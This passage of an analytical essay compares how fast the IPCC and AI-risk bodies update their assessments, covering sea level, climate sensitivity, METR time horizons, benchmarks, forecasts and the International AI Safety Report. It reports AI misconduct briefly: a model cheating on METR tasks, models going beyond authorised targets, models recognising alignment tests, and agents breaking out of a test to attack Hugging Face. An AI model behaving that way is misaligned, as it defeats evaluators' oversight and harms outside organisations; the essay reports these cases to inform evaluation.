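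The IPCC took two more reports to fix the omission. In 2013 it included some faster ice flow but described the possible collapse of Antarctic ice resting on the sea floor only in words, as an extra rise of up to "several tenths of a metre". It had an estimate based on structured interviews with experts. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IPCC rejected this estimate because nobody had documented the experts' reasoning, so readers couldn't have traced the estimate to physical evidence. In 2021 the IPCC published numbers that drew on such interviews and on a model of collapsing ice cliffs, but labelled them low confidence and kept them out of the main range.

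Caution was sometimes right. A 2016 study of collapsing ice cliffs contributed to the high projections of the following years. The IPCC's 2019 special report on oceans and ice left the study's results out of its main projections because the surface melt rates were too high, which made the timing and size of the ice loss uncertain. Two years later, the IPCC could use an improved version in its low-confidence projections.

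### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It's close to a fixed property of the planet, so assessments of it should change only when scientists learn something.

| Assessment | Sensitivity range |
|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C |
| IPCC, 1990, 1996 and 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C |
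| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C |

Over 34 years, the range changed only at its lower end, which the IPCC raised by half a degree in 2007 and lowered by the same amount in 2013, partly because the planet had been warming more slowly than expected. The IPCC then halved the width of the range in a single report.

A constant range doesn't prove slow updating. On Augenblick and Rabin's test, an estimate should move only as much as uncertainty falls, and decades of research did little to reduce the uncertainty about clouds, which is the largest source. Brysse and colleagues suggest anchoring as another possible explanation. Once scientists have accepted a figure such as 3°C, they tend to keep it until someone brings strong evidence against it, and they demand stronger evidence the longer the figure has stood.

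The way the IPCC narrowed its range in 2021 suggests that it could have done so earlier. It combined evidence from the physics of clouds and other processes, from warming since the 19th century and from ancient climates. If three independent lines of evidence each support a range 3°C wide around the same centre, together they support a range about 1.7°C wide (3 divided by the square root of 3), which is close to what the IPCC published. A panel that judged each line separately, as in the earlier example with three weak studies, would keep the old range indefinitely.

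In 2006, the climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves used Bayes' rule to combine several lines of evidence and concluded that the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C was below 5%. Other researchers reasonably doubted that the lines were as independent as the calculation required. A team of 25 researchers published a much more thorough combination in 2020, and the IPCC adopted a very similar range in 2021. The reassuring part of the 2006 result therefore took 15 years to reach the IPCC's range, although the IPCC took only one year to adopt a range like the larger team's.

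The 2021 authors also did not follow the newest climate models, which on average had a higher sensitivity than the other evidence supported. Taking those models at face value would have raised projected warming by the end of the century from 1.9°C to 2.5°C in a medium-emissions scenario, according to a study that Slangen and colleagues cite. They instead used simpler models, which they adjusted to fit the assessed sensitivity. This choice suggests that the institution does not always lean towards alarm or adopt every new result in full.

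### "Erring on the side of least drama"

Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. They call this bias "erring on the side of least drama" and describe it as an unintended product of scientific virtues. They don't accuse anyone of hiding results.

Sea level is the strongest case that Brysse and colleagues give. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic sea ice is another of their cases. In the summer of 2007 it shrank below the worst case in the IPCC's models, and in 2012 it set a new record low. They also point to thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere and which the IPCC had left out of its projections.

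In their ozone example, by contrast, the scientists overpredicted. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011. The episode shows how scientists might learn to understate danger, though it isn't evidence that they do. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses for some climate scenarios were worse than the figures in the IPCC's report.

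Brysse and colleagues think fear of public attack only partly explains why errors go mainly one way, since the IPCC draws on scientists from many countries with different politics. They put more weight on norms that scientists share everywhere, such as restraint and a distrust of emotion. The usual 5% standard of proof also makes errors in that direction more likely. Geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry or political party cared about the answer. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups than in individuals, but say this needs more research.

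Garner and colleagues' database supports part of this. For high emissions, most of the upper estimates in individual studies exceed the IPCC's upper figure. But they point out that the IPCC may have reported a narrower range of outcomes. Its 2013 range for 2100 under high emissions, 0.52–0.98 m, covered the middle two-thirds of the probability. If the probabilities followed a bell curve, the 95th percentile would be about 1.15 m, so the choice of percentile alone could account for a difference of 17 cm. That is too small to explain the gap with studies that go above two metres, though some of those set out to describe the worst that a coastal planner might face.

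### How well does the thesis hold up?

Brysse and colleagues admit they had few cases. They relied on other people's comparisons of projections with outcomes, some of which shared much of their data, and their evidence mostly stops around 2009. Cases like these are also the ones people notice. Scientists wrote about Arctic sea ice in 2007 and 2012 because it reached record lows in those years, and no September from 2013 to 2025 had less ice than September 2012.

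The IPCC's most important projections are of temperature, and they have been fairly accurate. The 0.33°C of warming between 1990 and 2006 fell in the upper part of the range projected in 2001. An earlier comparison that Brysse and colleagues cite found that the 1990 report had projected too much warming and that the next three, taken together, were about right. Brysse and colleagues argue that a mixture of accurate projections and underestimates, with few overestimates, still suggests a tendency to underestimate. That's reasonable, but it means the tendency applies to certain subjects rather than to the whole assessment.

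More recent sea-level projections have also been more accurate. Slangen and colleagues compared the 2013 projections with observations from 2007 to 2018 and found them "highly consistent". The observed totals were close to the middle of the projected range, as were the contributions from Antarctica, Greenland and the expansion of warming water. The observed contribution from glaciers was at the low end of its range.

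This is good evidence that the IPCC corrected its earlier error. We can't infer much from it about the end of the century, because the disputed processes had barely begun by 2018. Sea level today could be the same whether or not an ice sheet will collapse in 2080. The "least drama" argument is mostly about the upper end of a projection, and twelve years of observations test only the middle.

One of Brysse and colleagues' examples no longer supports their argument. They noted that carbon dioxide emissions before the 2008 financial crisis were tracking the highest scenarios, so the "worst-case scenario" was coming true. Emissions later grew more slowly, and the scientists who design scenarios no longer think such high levels are plausible.

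### Summaries that lean severe

The best evidence for a lean in the other direction comes from *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026). It compares the IPCC's policy summaries with the longer technical summaries behind them, and newspaper articles with the policy summaries, across all six assessments. Large language models scored about 114,000 matched pairs of claims. At both stages, the wording shifted towards the more severe end of the source but stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepts. Most of the shift came from emphasising the higher numbers in a range.

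Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticised the IPCC's use of extreme scenarios, gives details of the method. Three models from different companies scored each pair from −2 (much milder than the source) to +2 (much more severe). In the policy summaries, the average shift was between 4% and 13% of the maximum, depending on the assessment, and newspapers added another 5% to 9%. A 13% shift is about a quarter of a point, which is the average if one claim in four becomes one point more severe and the rest don't change.

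The shift is therefore small, but it appeared in every assessment and with all three scoring models. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent readers. It's also debatable whether the shift is an error, since a summary for people who build sea walls should emphasize the high end of the range, where the damage is.

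Galiani and colleagues compared one IPCC text with another, while Brysse and colleagues compared IPCC projections with the real world and blamed habits that operate when authors first assess the research. The Galiani result therefore doesn't refute the idea that climate scientists play down their findings, although Pielke writes that it "comprehensively refutes" it.

Both were probably right about the 2007 assessment. By Pielke's account, its policy summaries leaned further towards the severe end than any others, but its sea-level range left out faster ice flow. A writer who quoted only "up to 59 cm" would therefore have stressed the severe end of the IPCC's range and still given a figure far below some of the estimates that scientists published soon afterwards.

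Galiani and colleagues' result counts against one part of the "least drama" explanation. If fear of seeming alarmist governed everything the IPCC's authors did, that fear should have shown most clearly in the summaries, because they get far more public attention than the technical text. Instead, the authors and governments who wrote them leaned slightly the other way. A high standard of proof in the technical chapters fits the evidence better than a general reluctance to alarm people.

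### Retiring the most extreme scenario

Climate projections start with assumptions about future emissions. For over a decade, the standard scenarios with the highest emissions were RCP8.5, published in 2011, and its successor, SSP5-8.5. The 8.5 refers to the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Many researchers treated these scenarios as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies.

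As early as 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi of the University of British Columbia argued that the scenario required an implausible return to coal. In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that calling it business as usual was misleading. The IPCC accepted much of this in 2021, when it noted that such high emissions were considered unlikely given changes in the energy sector, but it went on using the scenario for many of its projections.

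Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) published the replacement scenarios in April 2026, 16 months after submitting the paper. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster quote their explanation that the old high emission levels "have become implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, the new set will feed into the next IPCC report, which the university expects in 2028 or 2029. On that schedule, the change will reach IPCC reports at least 11 years after the 2017 criticism.

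Lowering the ceiling on climate sensitivity, which was good news, took 15 years, no faster than the upward corrections. Critics of the 2007 sea-level range waited six years for a partial fix and 14 for published numbers on more extreme ice loss. Three hand-picked cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest an institution that is slow in both directions more than one that resists only bad news.

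Some of the delay over the scenario is excusable. The words "have become" matter, because renewable energy was far more expensive in 2011 and nobody could be sure it would get so cheap. Pielke, though, thinks the scenario was never plausible and survived because it suited climate modellers. Modelling groups around the world also need years to run each new set of scenarios, and they must all use the same ones to compare results. The IPCC doesn't design the scenarios, so it has to wait for the researchers who do. Still, energy prices and policies change quickly, so expectations about emissions should have been among the first to change.

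A scenario is an assumption about emissions, and researchers corrected this one partly because the world had changed. President Donald Trump responded to the correction by announcing that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a group of scenario researchers, notes that by preliminary estimates even the lowest new scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C, and that warming under the highest could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

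The change will also make the next sea-level projection harder to interpret. The IPCC's current upper figure of 1.01 m assumes an emissions scenario that scientists have just abandoned. With lower emissions, the figure could fall in the next report even if researchers have become more worried about Antarctica, and a reader who saw only the headline range would take the drop as good news about the ice.

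## How quickly does the evidence about AI change, and how reliable is it?

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold between annual reports. Sea level, by contrast, rises by a few millimetres a year, so the sea level figures in a six-year-old IPCC report are still roughly accurate.

### METR's time horizon

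*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to complete it. This length indicates how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Success rates can still vary widely among tasks of that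 length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest.

| METR's estimate published | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
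| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The doubling time has been getting shorter. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

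An institution can keep up with a steady trend by forecasting it, but here the forecast would have been far too low. Applying the seven-month doubling time to the March 2025 figure of 59 minutes would have predicted about 7 hours by November 2026. The measured figure was nearly six times as long as forecast.

### The trend is firmer than the individual numbers

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide mainly because the suite had too few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on most of the tasks in the new suite.

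METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of curve cut the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the first row of the table, solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours. The post objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks.

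Cheating can affect the results more than all these errors. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. Systematic errors in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how quickly they double. *WeirdML Time Horizons*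 applied METR's idea to a separate benchmark and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, although its horizon for Opus 4.6 was 38 hours, three times METR's.

Equal doublings may not represent equal progress, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the finding is right, the doublings of 2025 and 2026 represent more progress than many earlier ones.

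### Benchmarks that stop working

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. In January 2025, Phan et al.'s paper *Humanity's Last Exam* reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable. The early models had no tools, while a model with a search engine can look up facts. The exam's makers also kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which lowered the first scores. Many of the questions have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. Still, these problems probably don't explain most of the 66-point rise. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on a refined,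 1,000-question version of the exam.

Other benchmarks are at or near their maximum scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Later models can't score above 100%, so an institution that watched only such scores would think progress had stopped. Contamination, where models have seen some of the test problems in training, makes progress look greater than it is. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, had lost its value partly for this reason, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

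A model may also behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may be a real improvement, or Astra may have recognised the test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of a rival model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

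Suppose an institution thinks a model is 10% likely to be dangerous, that a safe model always passes a test, and that a dangerous one fails half the time. A pass should lower its estimate to 5.3%. But if a dangerous model detects the test nine times in ten and behaves safely when it does, it will pass 95% of the time, and a pass should lower the estimate only to 9.5%. A failure would still show that the model is dangerous, because in this example a safe model never fails. When models can detect tests, an institution can therefore revise its estimates less after good results than after bad ones, and should do so, without being biased towards severity.

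### How well have experts forecast AI progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

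Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. Low probabilities for events that happened don't by themselves show poor forecasting, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of 100 developments will still see about ten of them happen. The AI outcomes also weren't independent, since one burst of progress could produce them all. The figures are therefore strong evidence of one large error, but weaker evidence that these groups habitually underestimate AI.

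The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions the same people repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026.

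If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over 15 years, they would have given a solution in the first year about a 4% chance. They probably gave it less, since they expected AI to improve. So the result should have surprised them a lot, and they should have raised their other forecasts about AI in mathematics. The result doesn't prove that their 60% was unreasonable, because an event that is likely by 2040 can happen early.

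AI researchers also now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. Grace and colleagues asked them when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in a 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. When the 2023 survey asked a similar-sounding question, about automating every occupation, the answer was 2116. This 69-year difference from a change of wording suggests that much of any movement between surveys could be noise.

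Both revisions in these surveys went in the same direction, but two revisions allow only one comparison, and different people answered each time. The expert panel can't yet add much because it has produced only one revision. It repeated a question from its first wave for the first time in 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

People who follow the evidence closely have been surprised in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but the actual figure was a little over 2 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated progress. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, this felt "much too conservative" (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated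 AI capabilities (again)*). In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, so her original forecast was low but not absurdly so.

The largest recent revision rests on evidence that outsiders can't inspect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

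Days later, the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario brought their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their model might contain errors. A reader who knows METR's conclusion but hasn't seen its evidence should probably revise their estimates by less than METR's own staff would.

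### Developers who were slower with AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but estimated that it had saved them about 20% of their time (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

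METR then tried to repeat the experiment with AI tools from late 2025. METR (2026) estimates that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

The follow-up also had a flaw that more data wouldn't fix. The experiment required developers to do some tasks without AI, but many had come to rely on it so heavily that they refused. The data therefore probably left out the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, perhaps by much more than it measured, and is redesigning the study.

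An institution that concluded from the first trial that AI doesn't help programmers would have had to reverse itself within a year, but not if it had limited the finding to early-2025 tools and experts working on familiar code. The trial's finding that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them has held up. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported working three times as fast with AI at the median, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

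Test results can also overstate how well models do real work, because real work is messier. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same week, reported that the company's models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

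Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to estimate the longest real tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Those extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a general index of benchmark scores, and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible.

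Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026, which matters more for updating than the 30-fold gap in length. If real-world horizons were 30 times shorter but doubled just as fast, they would reach any given length about 18 months later, since 30-fold growth takes about five doublings. Four months of data from one company can't establish that growth is slower, but if the pattern continues, METR's trend will be a poor guide to how soon AI changes research.

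### Evidence about capability and evidence about harm

Nearly all of these findings concern what AI systems can do. Researchers can produce more of this evidence whenever they have access to a model. One METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes a week or two. Evidence of harm appears only after something goes wrong, somebody notices and the people involved disclose it. METR's collection of incidents had reached just 44 cases across all the leading companies.

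Disagreements about harm from AI persist when there are no outcomes to settle them. Longterm Wiki reports that experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The groups barely converged despite structured debate, and their equal accuracy on near-term questions gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* expresses the hope that questions resolving by 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

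The right gain for capability is high. An annual estimate of the time horizon is often uncertain by one doubling either way. The seven-month and 3.6-month trends differ by 1.6 doublings a year. If a forecast of the year's growth is typically wrong by half that, or 0.8 doublings, the earlier formula gives a gain of about 0.77. If the estimate's interval is as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, the gain falls to about 0.57. In both cases the institution should first add the growth it expected to its previous estimate, then apply the gain to the remaining difference from the new estimate. It should also keep a wide range around the level, because an error in the human times affects every model and won't average out as more results arrive.

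The gain is usually much lower for the frequency of harm. Suppose an institution expects one serious incident a year, and is as confident as if it had seen four incidents in four years. If three incidents then happen in one year, it has in effect seen seven in five years, so it should raise its estimate to 1.4 a year. That is a fifth of the way from one to three, a gain of 0.2. If no incidents happen that year, it should lower its estimate to 0.8.

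That calculation assumes that old experience still applies. If models have become far more capable, four quiet years with weaker ones might count as only one. The three incidents would then raise the estimate by 0.5, to 2 a year. Evidence about capability can therefore change how an institution should interpret evidence about harm, even before any harm occurs.

A single well-documented case can show that a kind of harm is possible. The attack on Hugging Face was enough to show that agents could break out of a company's test and attack an outside organisation. But one attack provides little evidence about whether to expect another every month or every ten years.

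## How have international reports on AI risk changed since 2024?

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel have to present this fast-changing evidence in text that many experts can accept. The two series comprise at least eight documents issued since May 2024. Yoshua Bengio chaired or co-chaired the work on all of them, so agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than it looks. The documents cover many of the same risks in similar words, so a reader can compare their sentences to see when each one changed.

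### Dates, evidence and approval

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings of 75 experts six months after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The full report followed in January 2025, with 96 experts. Over 100 experts contributed to the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026.

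The team also issued two shorter Key Updates in late 2025. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities and what they meant for several risks. The November update covered technical safeguards and risk management.

| Document | Newest evidence | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Spring 2024 | May 2024 |
| First full report | 5 December 2024 | January 2025 |
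| First Key Update | About August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Second full report | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| UN preliminary report | Between March and June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| UN brief on loss of control | Late August 2026 | 21 September 2026 |

Some of these evidence dates are inferences. The interim report discusses Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and published its report less than four months later.

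Publication lags are short for consensus bodies. The Safety Report team usually needs about two months, while the IPCC took about six for its latest physical science report. One reason the lags are short is that neither body needs government approval for its text.

The Safety Report now shows readers less of the disagreement behind it. The interim report has a page headed "Differing views", a little like the dissenting footnotes in American intelligence estimates. The two full reports list no such page in their contents. The writers still say when experts disagree, but readers can't easily tell who objected to which sentence.

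The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the advisory panel for the interim report and the January 2025 report, but it isn't among the countries that the February 2026 report names. Since the nominees only give advice, this may not have affected the report's wording.

### The late note on o3

The January 2025 report was already out of date when it was published. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that did far better than any earlier one on difficult tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning.

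Bengio added a signed note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test that many experts, "including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or speed up, and reminded readers that AI had gained abilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. He also wrote that there was no evidence yet about o3's real-world effects, and that the available information could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

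One person used the note to update the report within weeks, without changing the text that 96 people had agreed on, including the key findings. Footnotes in the key findings direct readers to the note.

### How old the evidence gets

If a report comes out once a year with a two-month publication lag, its evidence is two months old on publication day and 14 months old just before the next edition. That is what happened with the January 2025 report, whose successor appeared 14 months after the writers had stopped work. In the research cited by the UN panel, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. So by the end of the cycle the report is behind by

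14 / 7 = 2 doublings, a factor of 4

or

14 / 4 = 3.5 doublings, a factor of about 11

| Age of the evidence | Growth since then, if doubling takes seven months | Growth since then, if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 11 times |

Recent progress has been faster than this. At the February 2026 report's evidence cutoff, METR's recent time horizon estimates included 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. By November 2026, METR's estimate for the leading model was about a working week, roughly 17 times as long.

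Evidence in the International AI Safety Report can be 14 months old by the time the next edition appears. Twelve of those months come from the wait between editions, so faster reviewing could remove at most two. The October 2025 Key Update reduced the maximum age that year to about 10 months on the subjects it covered.

Bengio gave much the same reason for the Key Updates, writing in the foreword that AI was changing "too quickly for a single yearly publication", since important changes can take months or sometimes weeks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl add a psychological difficulty. Abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become footnotes in product announcements, and people who get used to them find it harder to judge how fast AI is improving. More frequent reports wouldn't necessarily solve this, because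 someone who looks every month may notice less change than someone who looks once a year.

An 11-fold increase in task length doesn't mean 11 times as much danger. Old evidence is the biggest problem for statements about what the best AI systems can do now. It matters much less for an explanation of why biological risk is hard to measure, which may stay true for years.

### Four judgements compared

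The table gives short quotations from the Safety Report series on four subjects.

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Slowdown "by far most likely" to some experts; very fast progress "possible or likely" to others | "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | Capabilities "have continued to improve" | Could "slow or plateau", continue, or "accelerate dramatically" |
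| Biological weapons | "no strong evidence" that current AI poses this risk | "some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" | "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | AI can provide "expert-level laboratory instructions" |
| Cyberattack | No "substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Can do "low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks" | "significant weaknesses" in carrying out whole attacks alone | Attackers are "actively using" AI |
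| Loss of human control | Current AI "lacks the capabilities to pose this risk" | The same words | Models can mislead evaluators, but evidence is "primarily from laboratory settings" | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks, but they are improving" |

### Pace of progress

The reports' judgement about future progress has barely changed. Both full reports and the interim report allow for anything from a slowdown to dramatic acceleration, so no result could have contradicted them. If experts are that divided, a wide range is an accurate summary of their views, but it does little to help governments decide what to prepare for.

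The reports' emphasis shifted away from a slowdown in AI progress. In May 2024, some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome. The February 2026 report treated it as one of several plausible outcomes and added that current trends were "consistent with continued improvement". The main new evidence was the success of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The o3 results appeared in December 2024, and Bengio's note responded the next month. The agreed text did not give these models a central place until October 2025, about ten months after the results, although the January report had already described the technique and said it might speed up progress.

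Statistical tests for slow updating require repeated forecasts of the same event, and the series includes one example. The May 2024 report projected that, if trends continued, some models would be trained with 40 to 100 times as much computing power by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023. The January 2025 report put the figure at roughly 100 times, the top of the earlier range. A single revision of an extrapolated trend can't show whether the reports generally update too slowly.

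Bengio and colleagues added two things to the February 2026 edition: forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Forecasts are more useful for judging the writers later, because they can turn out to be wrong.

The October 2025 update reports that the best models succeed half the time on coding tasks that take people over two hours. The February 2026 report gives a lower figure of about half an hour, but for tasks that agents complete "reliably". The lower figure reflects this stricter standard and doesn't mean that AI got worse. By the same standard, the length had been under 10 minutes a year earlier.

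### Help with biological weapons

The reports' assessment of biological risk changed in substance. In May 2024, the few available studies didn't clearly show that AI would help someone obtain a dangerous pathogen more easily than the internet would. By that December, researchers had run experiments in which a model sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. One company had also raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". The January 2025 report included both findings, so this evidence took at most eight months to appear.

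In 2025, one study found that language models could troubleshoot virology laboratory procedures better than 94% of the experts tested. Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May, and other developers did the same with their models over the summer. Bengio and colleagues reported all this in October, five months after Anthropic's decision. They called the evidence "limited and contested" because many of the studies had no peer review or independent replication.

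Part of the change in wording came from a switch from looking for proof of danger ("no strong evidence") to looking for proof of safety ("could not exclude"). Both statements could be true of the same model at the same time, so a reader who attributes the whole change in wording to new evidence will overestimate how much the evidence changed.

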